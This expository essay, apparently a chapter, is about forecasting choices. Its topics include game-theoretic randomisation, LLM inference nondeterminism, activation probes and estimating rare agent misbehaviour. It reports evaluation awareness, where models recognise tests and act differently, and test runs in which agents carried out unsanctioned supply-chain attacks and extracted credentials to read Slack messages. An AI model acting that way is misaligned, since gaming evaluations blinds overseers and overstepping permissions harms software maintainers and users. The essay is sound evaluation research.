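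The standard example is the game of matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin. The guesser wins if the sides match, and the chooser wins if they differ. If the chooser shows heads with probability *p*, a guesser who shows heads wins with probability *p*, and one who shows tails wins with probability 1 − *p*. A chooser who shows heads 60% of the time therefore loses 60% of games to a guesser who notices and always shows heads. The guesser can't exploit her only when *p* is one half, because heads and tails then give him the same chance of winning. He must also show heads half the time to protect himself. If both players do this, an onlooker's best forecast is that heads and tails are equally likely.

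In matching pennies, neither player prefers one side of the coin to the other. But opposition can create a tie even when the chooser has a clear preference. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two jobs with a margin of *m*, and surprising her friend is worth *u* to her, where *u* is more than *m*. He only wants to be right. If he names her preferred job with probability *q*, the two jobs are equally attractive to her when

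*q* = 1/2 + *m* / 2*u*

If surprise is worth 2 points to her, he should name the publisher 75% of the time and the hospital 25% of the time. She must take each job with 50% probability to keep him indifferent between the two predictions. Her preference for the publisher now affects his predictions but not her choices.

The same happens even when an agent strongly prefers one option, if surprise matters enough. Ruth prefers the publisher to the third job by 21 points, a gap her friend could easily measure. If surprising him were worth 30 points to her, he should predict the publisher 85% of the time, but she would still take each job half the time. Measuring her values more precisely wouldn't improve his forecast, because his own predictions help make the two jobs equally attractive to her.

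The probabilities depend on what each side has at stake. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two warehouses, and stopping a thief at the first is worth three times as much to him as stopping one at the second. The thief makes the guard indifferent between the two by going to the first 25% of the time, so the best forecast of the thief's choice is 25% for the first warehouse and 75% for the second.

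These calculations show what choosers should do against a capable opponent, but real choosers may act differently. Scriven warned that a chooser may not choose at random even when a predictor has no good reason to expect otherwise. He also thought that a chooser who could work out the prediction should do so rather than choose at random, because she would then surprise the predictor every time. This raises her success rate from 50% to 100% with two options, but only from 99% to 100% with a hundred.

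Tervo and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats use both methods. The rats chose between two options while a computer tried to predict their choices, and they earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. They used the history of the game to beat weaker predictors, but began to choose more randomly when they faced a stronger one that they couldn't beat this way. A better predictor can therefore make an agent harder to predict, if the agent loses something whenever the prediction is right.

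### AI models that recognise tests

Scriven noted that programmers could easily make a computer contrapredictive, meaning that it acts to falsify predictions about itself. Tests of an AI model can mislead even if it isn't contrapredictive, because it may recognise some of them and behave differently when it does. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

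People often behave differently in tests without meaning to deceive anyone. Office workers who know a fire alarm is a drill may stop to collect their coats, so timing them would overestimate how long they would take to leave in a real fire. Similarly, an agent that recognises a practice disk may delete the photographs on it because they belong to nobody, and the test would make it look more dangerous than it is. Another agent might look safer than it is because its training rewarded caution in situations that looked like tests, so it asks permission more often in them.

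The size of the error depends on two differences. Suppose a model does something harmful at rate *a* when it thinks it is in a test, and at rate *b* when it thinks the task is real. It recognises a share *r* of tests, and mistakes a share *f* of real tasks for tests. Then

rate in real use − rate in tests = (*r* − *f*)(*b* − *a*)

The error is zero if the model behaves the same way whatever it believes, or if it suspects a test equally often in tests and in real tasks. Suppose instead that it always recognizes real tasks as real, and that it does the harmful thing in 10% of the tasks it thinks are real and in none of those it thinks are tests.

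| Tests the model recognises | Harm rate in tests | Harm rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 20.6% | 7.9% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

On these assumptions, tests would miss about a fifth of the harm if the model recognised them at the rate seen in the training run, and nearly all of it if the model recognised 95% of them. A tester who knew *r* could correct for this by dividing the harm rate in tests by 1 − *r*. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a tester who counts only the tests that the model mentions recognising may underestimate *r*.

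Running more tests of the same kind doesn't remove this error. If a model recognises 95% of them as tests, a thousand tests include only about fifty that it mistakes for real tasks. The tester may not know which ones they are, and they may involve unusual tasks.

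## When the decision-maker is a program that can be copied

Nobody can test how consistent Ruth's choice was, because she would remember her first answer. A language model, the kind of program behind most AI agents, doesn't remember an earlier conversation unless somebody adds it to the model's input. The developer can save the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted to produce it, along with the input and the settings of the random number generator. The developer can then reload everything and repeat the decision a thousand times, which nobody can do with a brain.

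A language model chooses by comparing stored numbers, which its developer can read exactly. This undermines step 3 of the argument about near ties, the claim that some margins are smaller than the smallest error an observer can achieve. Yet engineers who send a model the same request twice often get different answers.

### How a language model picks a token

A language model writes one *token*, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far.

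The program then turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula that economists use for human choice, with a setting called the *temperature* in place of the noise setting μ. Suppose two tokens have scores of 5 and 4 and the rest are far behind. The first token has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, an 88% chance at 0.5, and a 62% chance at 2. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, which engineers call *greedy decoding*. After each choice, the program adds the token to the text and uses the longer text as input for the next choice.

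At higher temperatures, the program draws tokens with pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule generates from a starting number called the *seed*. Anyone with the seed can regenerate them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one way to make these draws repeatable in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang uses the seed to generate Gumbel noise, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. This is McFadden's random utility model, except that an observer with the seed can compute the noise.

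### Why a replay can go differently

Computers round the numbers in a language model after almost every step, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Each score in a language model comes from a huge number of such sums.

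Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the order of additions varies. Servers save time by processing several people's requests together in a *batch*, and the GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel parts for finishing in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical.

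*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that requires the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone in its batch, two processors share the work and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four requests, each processor takes whole requests and calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. The number of requests depends on how busy the server is. Users can't see this, so the variation looks random to them, while to the server's operator the batch size is an unrecorded input.

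*CertiSum* (2026) reports a test of 32 general-knowledge questions with greedy decoding, in which each set-up gave the same answers on every run. But putting the questions in batches of four changed 3 of the 32 answers, and both batching them and splitting the work across four GPUs changed 7.

A rounding error changes the chosen token only if it is large enough to reverse the order of the top two scores. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close those scores were by running a small model, TinyLlama, on 100 maths problems in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. The two formats gave different answers to 59 problems. In 30 of these, the top two tokens had exactly equal BF16 scores where the answers first differed. At comparable points in the answers that agreed, the median gap between the top two scores was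 about 5.9, while changing the format typically moved each score by only about 0.026. Du and colleagues attribute the other 29 differences to errors that built up earlier in the calculation.

Exact ties are common because BF16 stores so few digits. Between 16 and 32, for example, it can store only multiples of 1/8, so two scores less than 1/8 apart may be stored as the same number. The program then breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the token that comes first in its vocabulary, regardless of which score was higher before rounding.

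### One flipped token

Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and stopping each answer after 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City". When the lab replaced the parts of the software that add numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

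Flips are rare for any one token, but their effects last. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server handling several at once. The two answers to each request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, most had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. This is an observable case of Meehl's divergent causality, in which a slight difference grows.

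A longer answer is harder to reproduce exactly, because each token is another chance for two runs to differ. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of differing, two runs would match about 90% of the time at 100 tokens, 37% of the time at 1,000 tokens, and less than once in 20,000 tries at 10,000 tokens. The output of reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, should therefore be the hardest to reproduce.

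Yuan, Li and colleagues report this pattern in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025). They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table shows how much the results varied on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, when the models used BF16.

| Model | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average standard deviation of answer length |
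|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 119 tokens |

The results from the 12 set-ups have a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. Two laboratories using different set-ups could therefore test the same model on the same problems and disagree substantially about how good it is.

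In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model ranked two tokens differently in two runs. In one, it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Such reversals almost disappeared when the researchers switched from BF16, which has between two and three decimal digits of precision, to FP32, which has about seven. On a larger set of maths problems, over 90% of the first model's answers differed between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

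Outputs with different text can still produce the same result. Du and colleagues had another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, write programs in both 16-bit formats. Only 26% of the programs matched token for token, but in 98% of the pairs, either both programs passed their tests or both failed. On maths problems, the same model got 27 out of 100 right in one format and 28 in the other, yet 19 of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A forecaster could have predicted the total well but been wrong about many individual problems.

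A single token can determine what an agent does. Suppose an agent clearing disk space is about to write the name of the folder it will delete, and the first tokens of "logs" and "photos" have nearly equal scores. Which folder it deletes could then depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

### What exact replay costs

Engineers can make a program give the same answer every time by always adding numbers in the same order, but then the chip can't use the fastest order for each batch. Generating 1,000 short answers took Thinking Machines Lab 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of its repeatable software. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34% but still recommended the method mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

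Making one answer repeatable can also slow down requests from people who don't need a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens a second. They propose generating tokens the fast way, rechecking them in a fixed order, and going back whenever a token differs. More than half of requests never require going back.

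Zhao and colleagues found that repeatable software reduced a server's throughput by up to 74%. Their alternative method processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in fixed-size batches, filling empty places with dummy requests. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the repeatable software they compared it with. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that DeepSeek's own repeatable software has minimal overhead. Using 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) instead doubles memory use and running time, according to Yuan and colleagues, and still doesn't guarantee identical answers.

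A developer who only wants to replay a decision afterwards can avoid most of this overhead by keeping better records. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got results that matched to the last bit on ordinary software by fixing the type of GPU, the software versions, the number format, the way the work was split between GPUs and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number per step. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Results failed to match only with some software for models with compressed weights, where the order of additions depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

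Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of GPU on an ordinary processor, so a replay need not use the original hardware. Replay comes close to meeting Popper's demand for accountability, because the developer can list in advance exactly what he needs to know and how precisely. Unlike Ruth's friend, he can also check which item was wrong if the replay fails.

A user who reaches the same model over the internet has none of these records. When two tokens are nearly tied, the developer may therefore be able to predict which one the model will pick even though the user cannot.

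### From replay to forecast

A replay shows what a model did with a recorded input. To forecast what the model will do, we need the input before the model gets it. This is easy for a single question, because the developer can ask it ahead of time and see the answer. It is much harder for an agent, because each action brings new input, such as a web page, an error message, or a reply from a person or another agent.

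The owner of the photographs could copy his disk and watch a copy of the agent clear it. If the software, seed and batch sizes also matched, the copy would do exactly what the agent will do, as long as nothing else affects the agent. But the agent may stop halfway to ask, "Delete everything older than 2015?" The owner may answer without looking, or he may remember that his wedding photographs are among them, and copying the agent doesn't help predict which he will do. If the agent looks up advice online, the forecaster also needs to know what the page will contain that day.

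An approximate copy of the input may not be enough to predict the agent's choice. A practice disk with slightly different file names gives the tokens slightly different scores, which can reverse a near tie just as rounding can. Changes in the input may also move the scores much further than rounding does. A developer can use the weather forecasters' method and run many copies of the agent on slightly different disks. If every copy keeps the photographs, he has some evidence that small changes don't matter. If a fifth of them delete the photographs, he should forecast a range of outcomes. His forecast may be wrong if he misjudges how real disks differ from his practice ones, or if the agent recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

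### Irreducibility and Rice's theorem

Even a developer who has the exact input usually knows no way to find out what the model will do with it except to run the model. This may be a case of what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. His best-known candidate is a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour at the next step. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. When the row starts with a single black cell, nobody has found a way to calculate the middle cell's colour after a million steps that is much quicker than working through them, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

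Predicting the row of cells takes a great deal of calculation even though we know its starting state perfectly, whereas Suppes's doubling rule takes almost no calculation but requires a very precise starting number.

A language model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning repeats its whole calculation 10,000 times, and each round depends on the tokens from earlier rounds. There may well be no shorter way to work out the full text, but I know of no proof. Irreducibility means prediction takes a lot of computation, not that it is impossible. Unlike a friend with a scan of Ruth's brain, the model's developer already has a machine that can do the calculation, and he can start a copy an hour before the original.

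By running the model, he learns only how it responds to the inputs he tries. Suppose he wants to know whether any input would make the agent delete the photographs. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about questions of this kind. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

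The proof uses Turing's result on the halting problem:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever delete the photographs.
2. Take any program P. Write a new program that first runs P where it can't touch the photographs, and then deletes them if P stops.
3. The new program deletes the photographs if and only if P stops.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which is impossible.

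The theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but a checker may still be right about many programs and answer "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't rule out a well-founded forecast that a particular agent will keep the photographs 99% of the time. Engineers can also build a system that is easy to check. If the operating system gives the agent no permission to delete anything in the photographs folder, nobody has to analyse the agent's reasoning to know that it can't delete the photographs.

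Rice's theorem covers programs with no limits on memory or running time, but real agents have limited memory and usually a limit on how long they run. In principle, a developer could test an agent with these limits on every possible input, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>470</sup> different inputs of 100 tokens. That many inputs would be impossible to test in practice even if Rice's theorem were false.

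### Predicting from a model's activations

Researchers have looked for ways to predict what a model will do without running it to the end. As a model processes its input, it calculates many intermediate numbers, called *activations*. Researchers can record these before the model writes its first token and train a *probe*, a simple formula that uses them to predict the model's later behavior.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, asked a model with 8 billion weights to explain its reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions. They used probes to predict its answer from its activations at the last token of the question, before it wrote any reasoning. The probes did better than random guessing on all eight sets of questions, but on some sets they weren't much use.

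Ashok and May then let each probe predict only when its confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that the probe was right at least 90% of the time on practice data. Otherwise, the model answered as usual. Across 27 sets of questions, this cut computing by 65% on average and never reduced accuracy by more than 1.4 points. The probes could also predict whether the model would refuse a request. On a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, they made predictions for 83% of the prompts and were right more than 90% of the time. On a set of questions that included some with no known answer, they made predictions for only about 15%.

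This is a sensible way to forecast, because the probes make no prediction in doubtful cases. But beating random guessing doesn't show that the activations were needed. Anyone who reads a request for bomb-making instructions can guess that the model will refuse it. A better test is whether a probe beats a forecast based only on the words of the question.

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison, using probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.50. The Qwen models gave one answer to each problem, and the researchers took the most common of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B.

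| Model | Probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probes usually did better than both simple methods, so the activations contain information about the model's success that those methods miss. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length predicted success better than the probe did. A probe with a score of 0.64 still ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

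The probe's advantage over predictions based on the question's words shrank as GPT-OSS-20B did more reasoning. Ashok and May likewise found that their probes did worse when the model wrote longer answers. We should expect this if a long chain of reasoning settles things that were still open when the model finished reading the question. But part of the decline came from the probe being too simple. At the highest level of reasoning, a more flexible probe scored 0.76, so some of the information was still there in a form the simple probe couldn't use.

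A model's exact words are harder to predict than the result. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares probes for predicting tokens several places ahead with a baseline that used only token frequencies. It reports signs of planning in particular tasks but not in general text. One probe tests whether the rhyming word at the end of a line of verse can be predicted when the model has only just begun the line. A rhyme limits how the line can end, but in ordinary prose the model often has no reason to select its tenth word before it writes the first.

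### Asking the model what it will do

Another possible shortcut is to ask the model to predict its own answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes two tests of this. In one, the model must name the first, second or third word of the answer it would normally give. In the other, it reads a moral dilemma and must predict what it would conclude after reasoning step by step. The model also gives its immediate choice in response to a separate prompt, as a baseline. If the immediate choice matches the later conclusion as often as the prediction does, asking for a prediction has added nothing.

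Models have had some success at predicting themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Laine and colleagues in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several other models did "somewhat well" at predicting their own outputs. It also describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained some models to predict their own behaviour and others to predict the behaviour of those models. The models that predicted themselves did better, which Binder and colleagues took as evidence that these models were using information about themselves that the others didn't have.

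A model may predict its own behaviour correctly without any special knowledge of itself. Suppose most language models apologise when a user complains. A model that says it would apologise will probably be right, even if it is only drawing on what it has learned about language models in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore compares models' descriptions of themselves with forecasts based on how other models behave. It concludes that the descriptions are generic, and finds no sign that more capable models describe themselves better. It argues that this is a harder test than Binder and colleagues' comparison with a model trained to imitate the first, because the imitating model has seen only a limited number of examples.

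*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes a similar comparison for grammar, between models' answers to questions about sentences and the probabilities the models give those sentences. Models trained on similar text tend to agree with one another, so the paper concentrates on cases where they differ. It finds no clear evidence that a model's answers draw on special access to its own probabilities.

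These experiments test different abilities, so Binder and colleagues' result could hold for short answers to a single prompt even if models are poor at describing how they behave across many situations. An agent's supervisor usually needs to know how the agent will behave across many situations. If he has the exact prompt, he can run a copy of the model instead of asking it to predict its answer.

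Laine and colleagues also gave models scenarios in which two rules applied equally well, and asked each model which rule it would follow. All the models they tested did only slightly better than chance.

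## How well the actions of AI agents are forecast in practice

A developer who can't predict what an agent will do next may still be able to predict how often it will do something. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. In ten attempts from the same starting instructions, the model succeeded three times. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18.

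Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right in seven of the ten runs. A forecast that the model succeeds 30% of the time would be more useful, but ten runs are too few to establish it, because three successes in ten are reasonably consistent with true success rates from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten runs when AISI tested it, but chance alone could easily produce a difference that large. Estimating a 30% rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 900 runs.

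Evaluators can also measure how often an agent does things nobody asked for. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people's programs rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The filters that normally block this activity were off during the tests. A forecaster who predicted "no completed attack" for every run would have been right 71% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and every time for GPT-5.5.

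### Acts too rare to show up in tests

Many harmful acts are much rarer than this. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of deleting the owner's photographs each time it clears a disk, and that runs are independent. The chance that it keeps the photographs in *n* test runs in a row is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an agent has probability *p* of deleting its owner's photographs on each run, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* independent test runs falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean test runs, a developer can put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1 in 1,000 on the true rate. That may reassure a single owner, but if a million owners each ran an agent with that failure rate once, it would delete the photographs of about 1,000 of them.

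| True rate | Chance that 3,000 test runs are all clean | Expected deletions in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 |

If an agent deletes its owner's photographs at a rate of 1 in 100,000, an owner who predicts that it will keep his will almost certainly be right. About ten owners in a million can be expected to lose photographs, but nobody can say in advance which ones. The number will probably be between 4 and 17, and the chance that it will be zero is only about 1 in 22,000.

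Showing that a behavior occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without it. Developers can afford that for short answers but not for long tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million.

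### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test in which a model doesn't misbehave doesn't show how close it came to misbehaving. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this using each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will contain a particular harmful behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 nearly always gets a safe answer, so an ordinary test can't distinguish it from a harmless one. But if the behaviour is writing a specific sentence, a developer can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without generating thousands of answers.

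The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually effective one. Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. If *p* is the highest probability to expect among *n* queries, then

−ln *p* ≈ *C* / *n*<sup>*k*</sup>

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimated from the ten highest values in a small test set. Suppose the highest value is 1 in a million among 100 queries and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase, the highest value will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

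The researchers tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72% across all test sizes. Their forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the worst, did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

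The total risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If the elicitation probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

If each of 10,000 independent queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unwanted action, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk from 1,000 test queries, and their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. A developer could still use such a forecast to tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a hundred.

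Forecasting agents this way is harder. An agent can reach the same harmful result through many sequences of actions, so the developer would have to estimate the probability of that result by running the agent repeatedly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities from repeated answers, usually 100 per query. 75% of the time, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-protecting options in multiple-choice questions, but they accept that such answers might not reflect what a model does with more open-ended prompts.

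### Replaying past conversations

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their later queries from the same source, but a developer about to release a model needs to know how it will respond to real users' requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers describe replaying conversations that people had with an earlier model. They stop each conversation before one of the earlier model's replies, have the new model write that reply, and count how often it misbehaves. The method resembles an ensemble forecast, except that the starting points come from real users.

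OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from its GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they could see data from real use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model, and the other used the rate in a set of especially challenging conversations. The table shows how often the simulation was closer to the actual rate.

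| Simpler forecast | Rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | Rates that changed less |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate as the previous model | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |
| Rate in challenging conversations | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

Overall, the simulation forecast only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour more accurately than the previous model's rate did. But developers can't learn of a change from a forecast that assumes the rate will stay the same. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

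The simulation can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new model's conversations, or because the test environment differs from the real one. To measure the effect of the conversations, the researchers compared how GPT-5.4 continued conversations begun with GPT-5.2 and conversations begun with GPT-5.4. To measure the effect of the environment, they compared GPT-5.4's replies when continuing its own old conversations with its behaviour in real use. Differences in the environment, such as imperfect copies of the tools a model uses, caused more error than differences in the conversations. This is discouraging for forecasting agents, which rely on tools much more than chatbots do.

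Because the simulation uses real requests, the models showed evaluation awareness about as often in it as in real use, which wasn't true of traditional tests (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). Outside evaluators can't easily repeat the work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to private conversations and so depend on developers for the most informative evidence.

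Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a similar simulation with an agent, using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 1 per 1,600 tasks and 1 per 740. In one case, GPT-6 Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. Although it had fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, it had more for searching for credentials. An agent that is safer on average can therefore be more likely to do a particular harmful thing.

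### Forecasting from a model's values

Replaying old requests doesn't help much in predicting how a model will respond to requests nobody has made yet, but knowing what the model values might. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a random utility model to the answers. It found that one consistent set of values accounted for a model's choices better in more capable models. As with Ruth's choices between pairs of jobs, consistent values would rule out some patterns of answers in advance.

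This may help us predict a model's answers, but it's less clear that it helps us predict an agent's actions, because the researchers inferred values from the preferences that models stated. An agent that ranks family photographs above free disk space in every questionnaire might still delete a folder of them without looking inside. It might also not be acting on those values at all. In Maoz and colleagues' charity experiment, people's ratings of the charities were almost no help in predicting which key they would press when both charities would get the same amount. To show that a model's stated values predict its actions, researchers would have to compare them with what it does during real tasks.

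### Consistent and scattered failures

Suppose two agents each delete the photographs on 1% of disks. Agent A deletes them if and only if the folder's name contains an accent. Agent B has a 1% chance of deleting them on any disk. Once A's developer notices the pattern, he can predict every deletion, but B's developer can predict only the rate.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these kinds of failure by splitting a model's error into two parts:

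error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results vary between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. For one disk, a deletion counts as 1 and keeping the photographs, the right result, counts as 0. If an agent deletes them with probability *p*, its average result is *p*, so its squared bias is *p*<sup>2</sup> and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The total error is their sum, *p*, so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. It is zero for agent A on the disks where it fails, and 99% for agent B.

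Researchers took at least 30 samples for most questions from models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, using science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Models' failures were more scattered, measured as higher error-incoherence, on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate, so differences in difficulty between questions probably don't fully explain the pattern.

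On easy questions, the failures of larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' failures tended to be more scattered, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

Error-incoherence can rise when an agent improves, so higher error-incoherence in more capable agents doesn't mean they are harder to forecast. If an agent's chance of deleting the photographs on a disk falls from 50% to 1%, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 99%, but its behaviour becomes much easier to predict. This calculation uses squared errors, as Hägele and colleagues did for programming tasks. They also point out that a model can make fewer errors while having higher error-incoherence. Their measure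 describes how an agent's failures are distributed, and a forecaster also needs to know how common those failures are.

### Five runs of every task

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency more directly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, running each task five times. If a share *p̂* of the runs succeeded, the task's consistency score was

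(2*p̂* − 1)<sup>2</sup>

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, 0.36 if it succeeds in four, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. All the models had low average scores. Using only five runs makes an inconsistent agent look more consistent than it is. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because four or five of its five results would often match by chance.

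Rabanser and colleagues scored the overall reliability of agents by combining consistency with measures of how well agents cope with changes and estimate their own chances of success. Reliability improved only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

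Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Most models coped well when researchers made tools fail on purpose, but many did worse when researchers only reworded the instructions. A forecast based on one wording may therefore be wrong when users ask for the same thing in other words.

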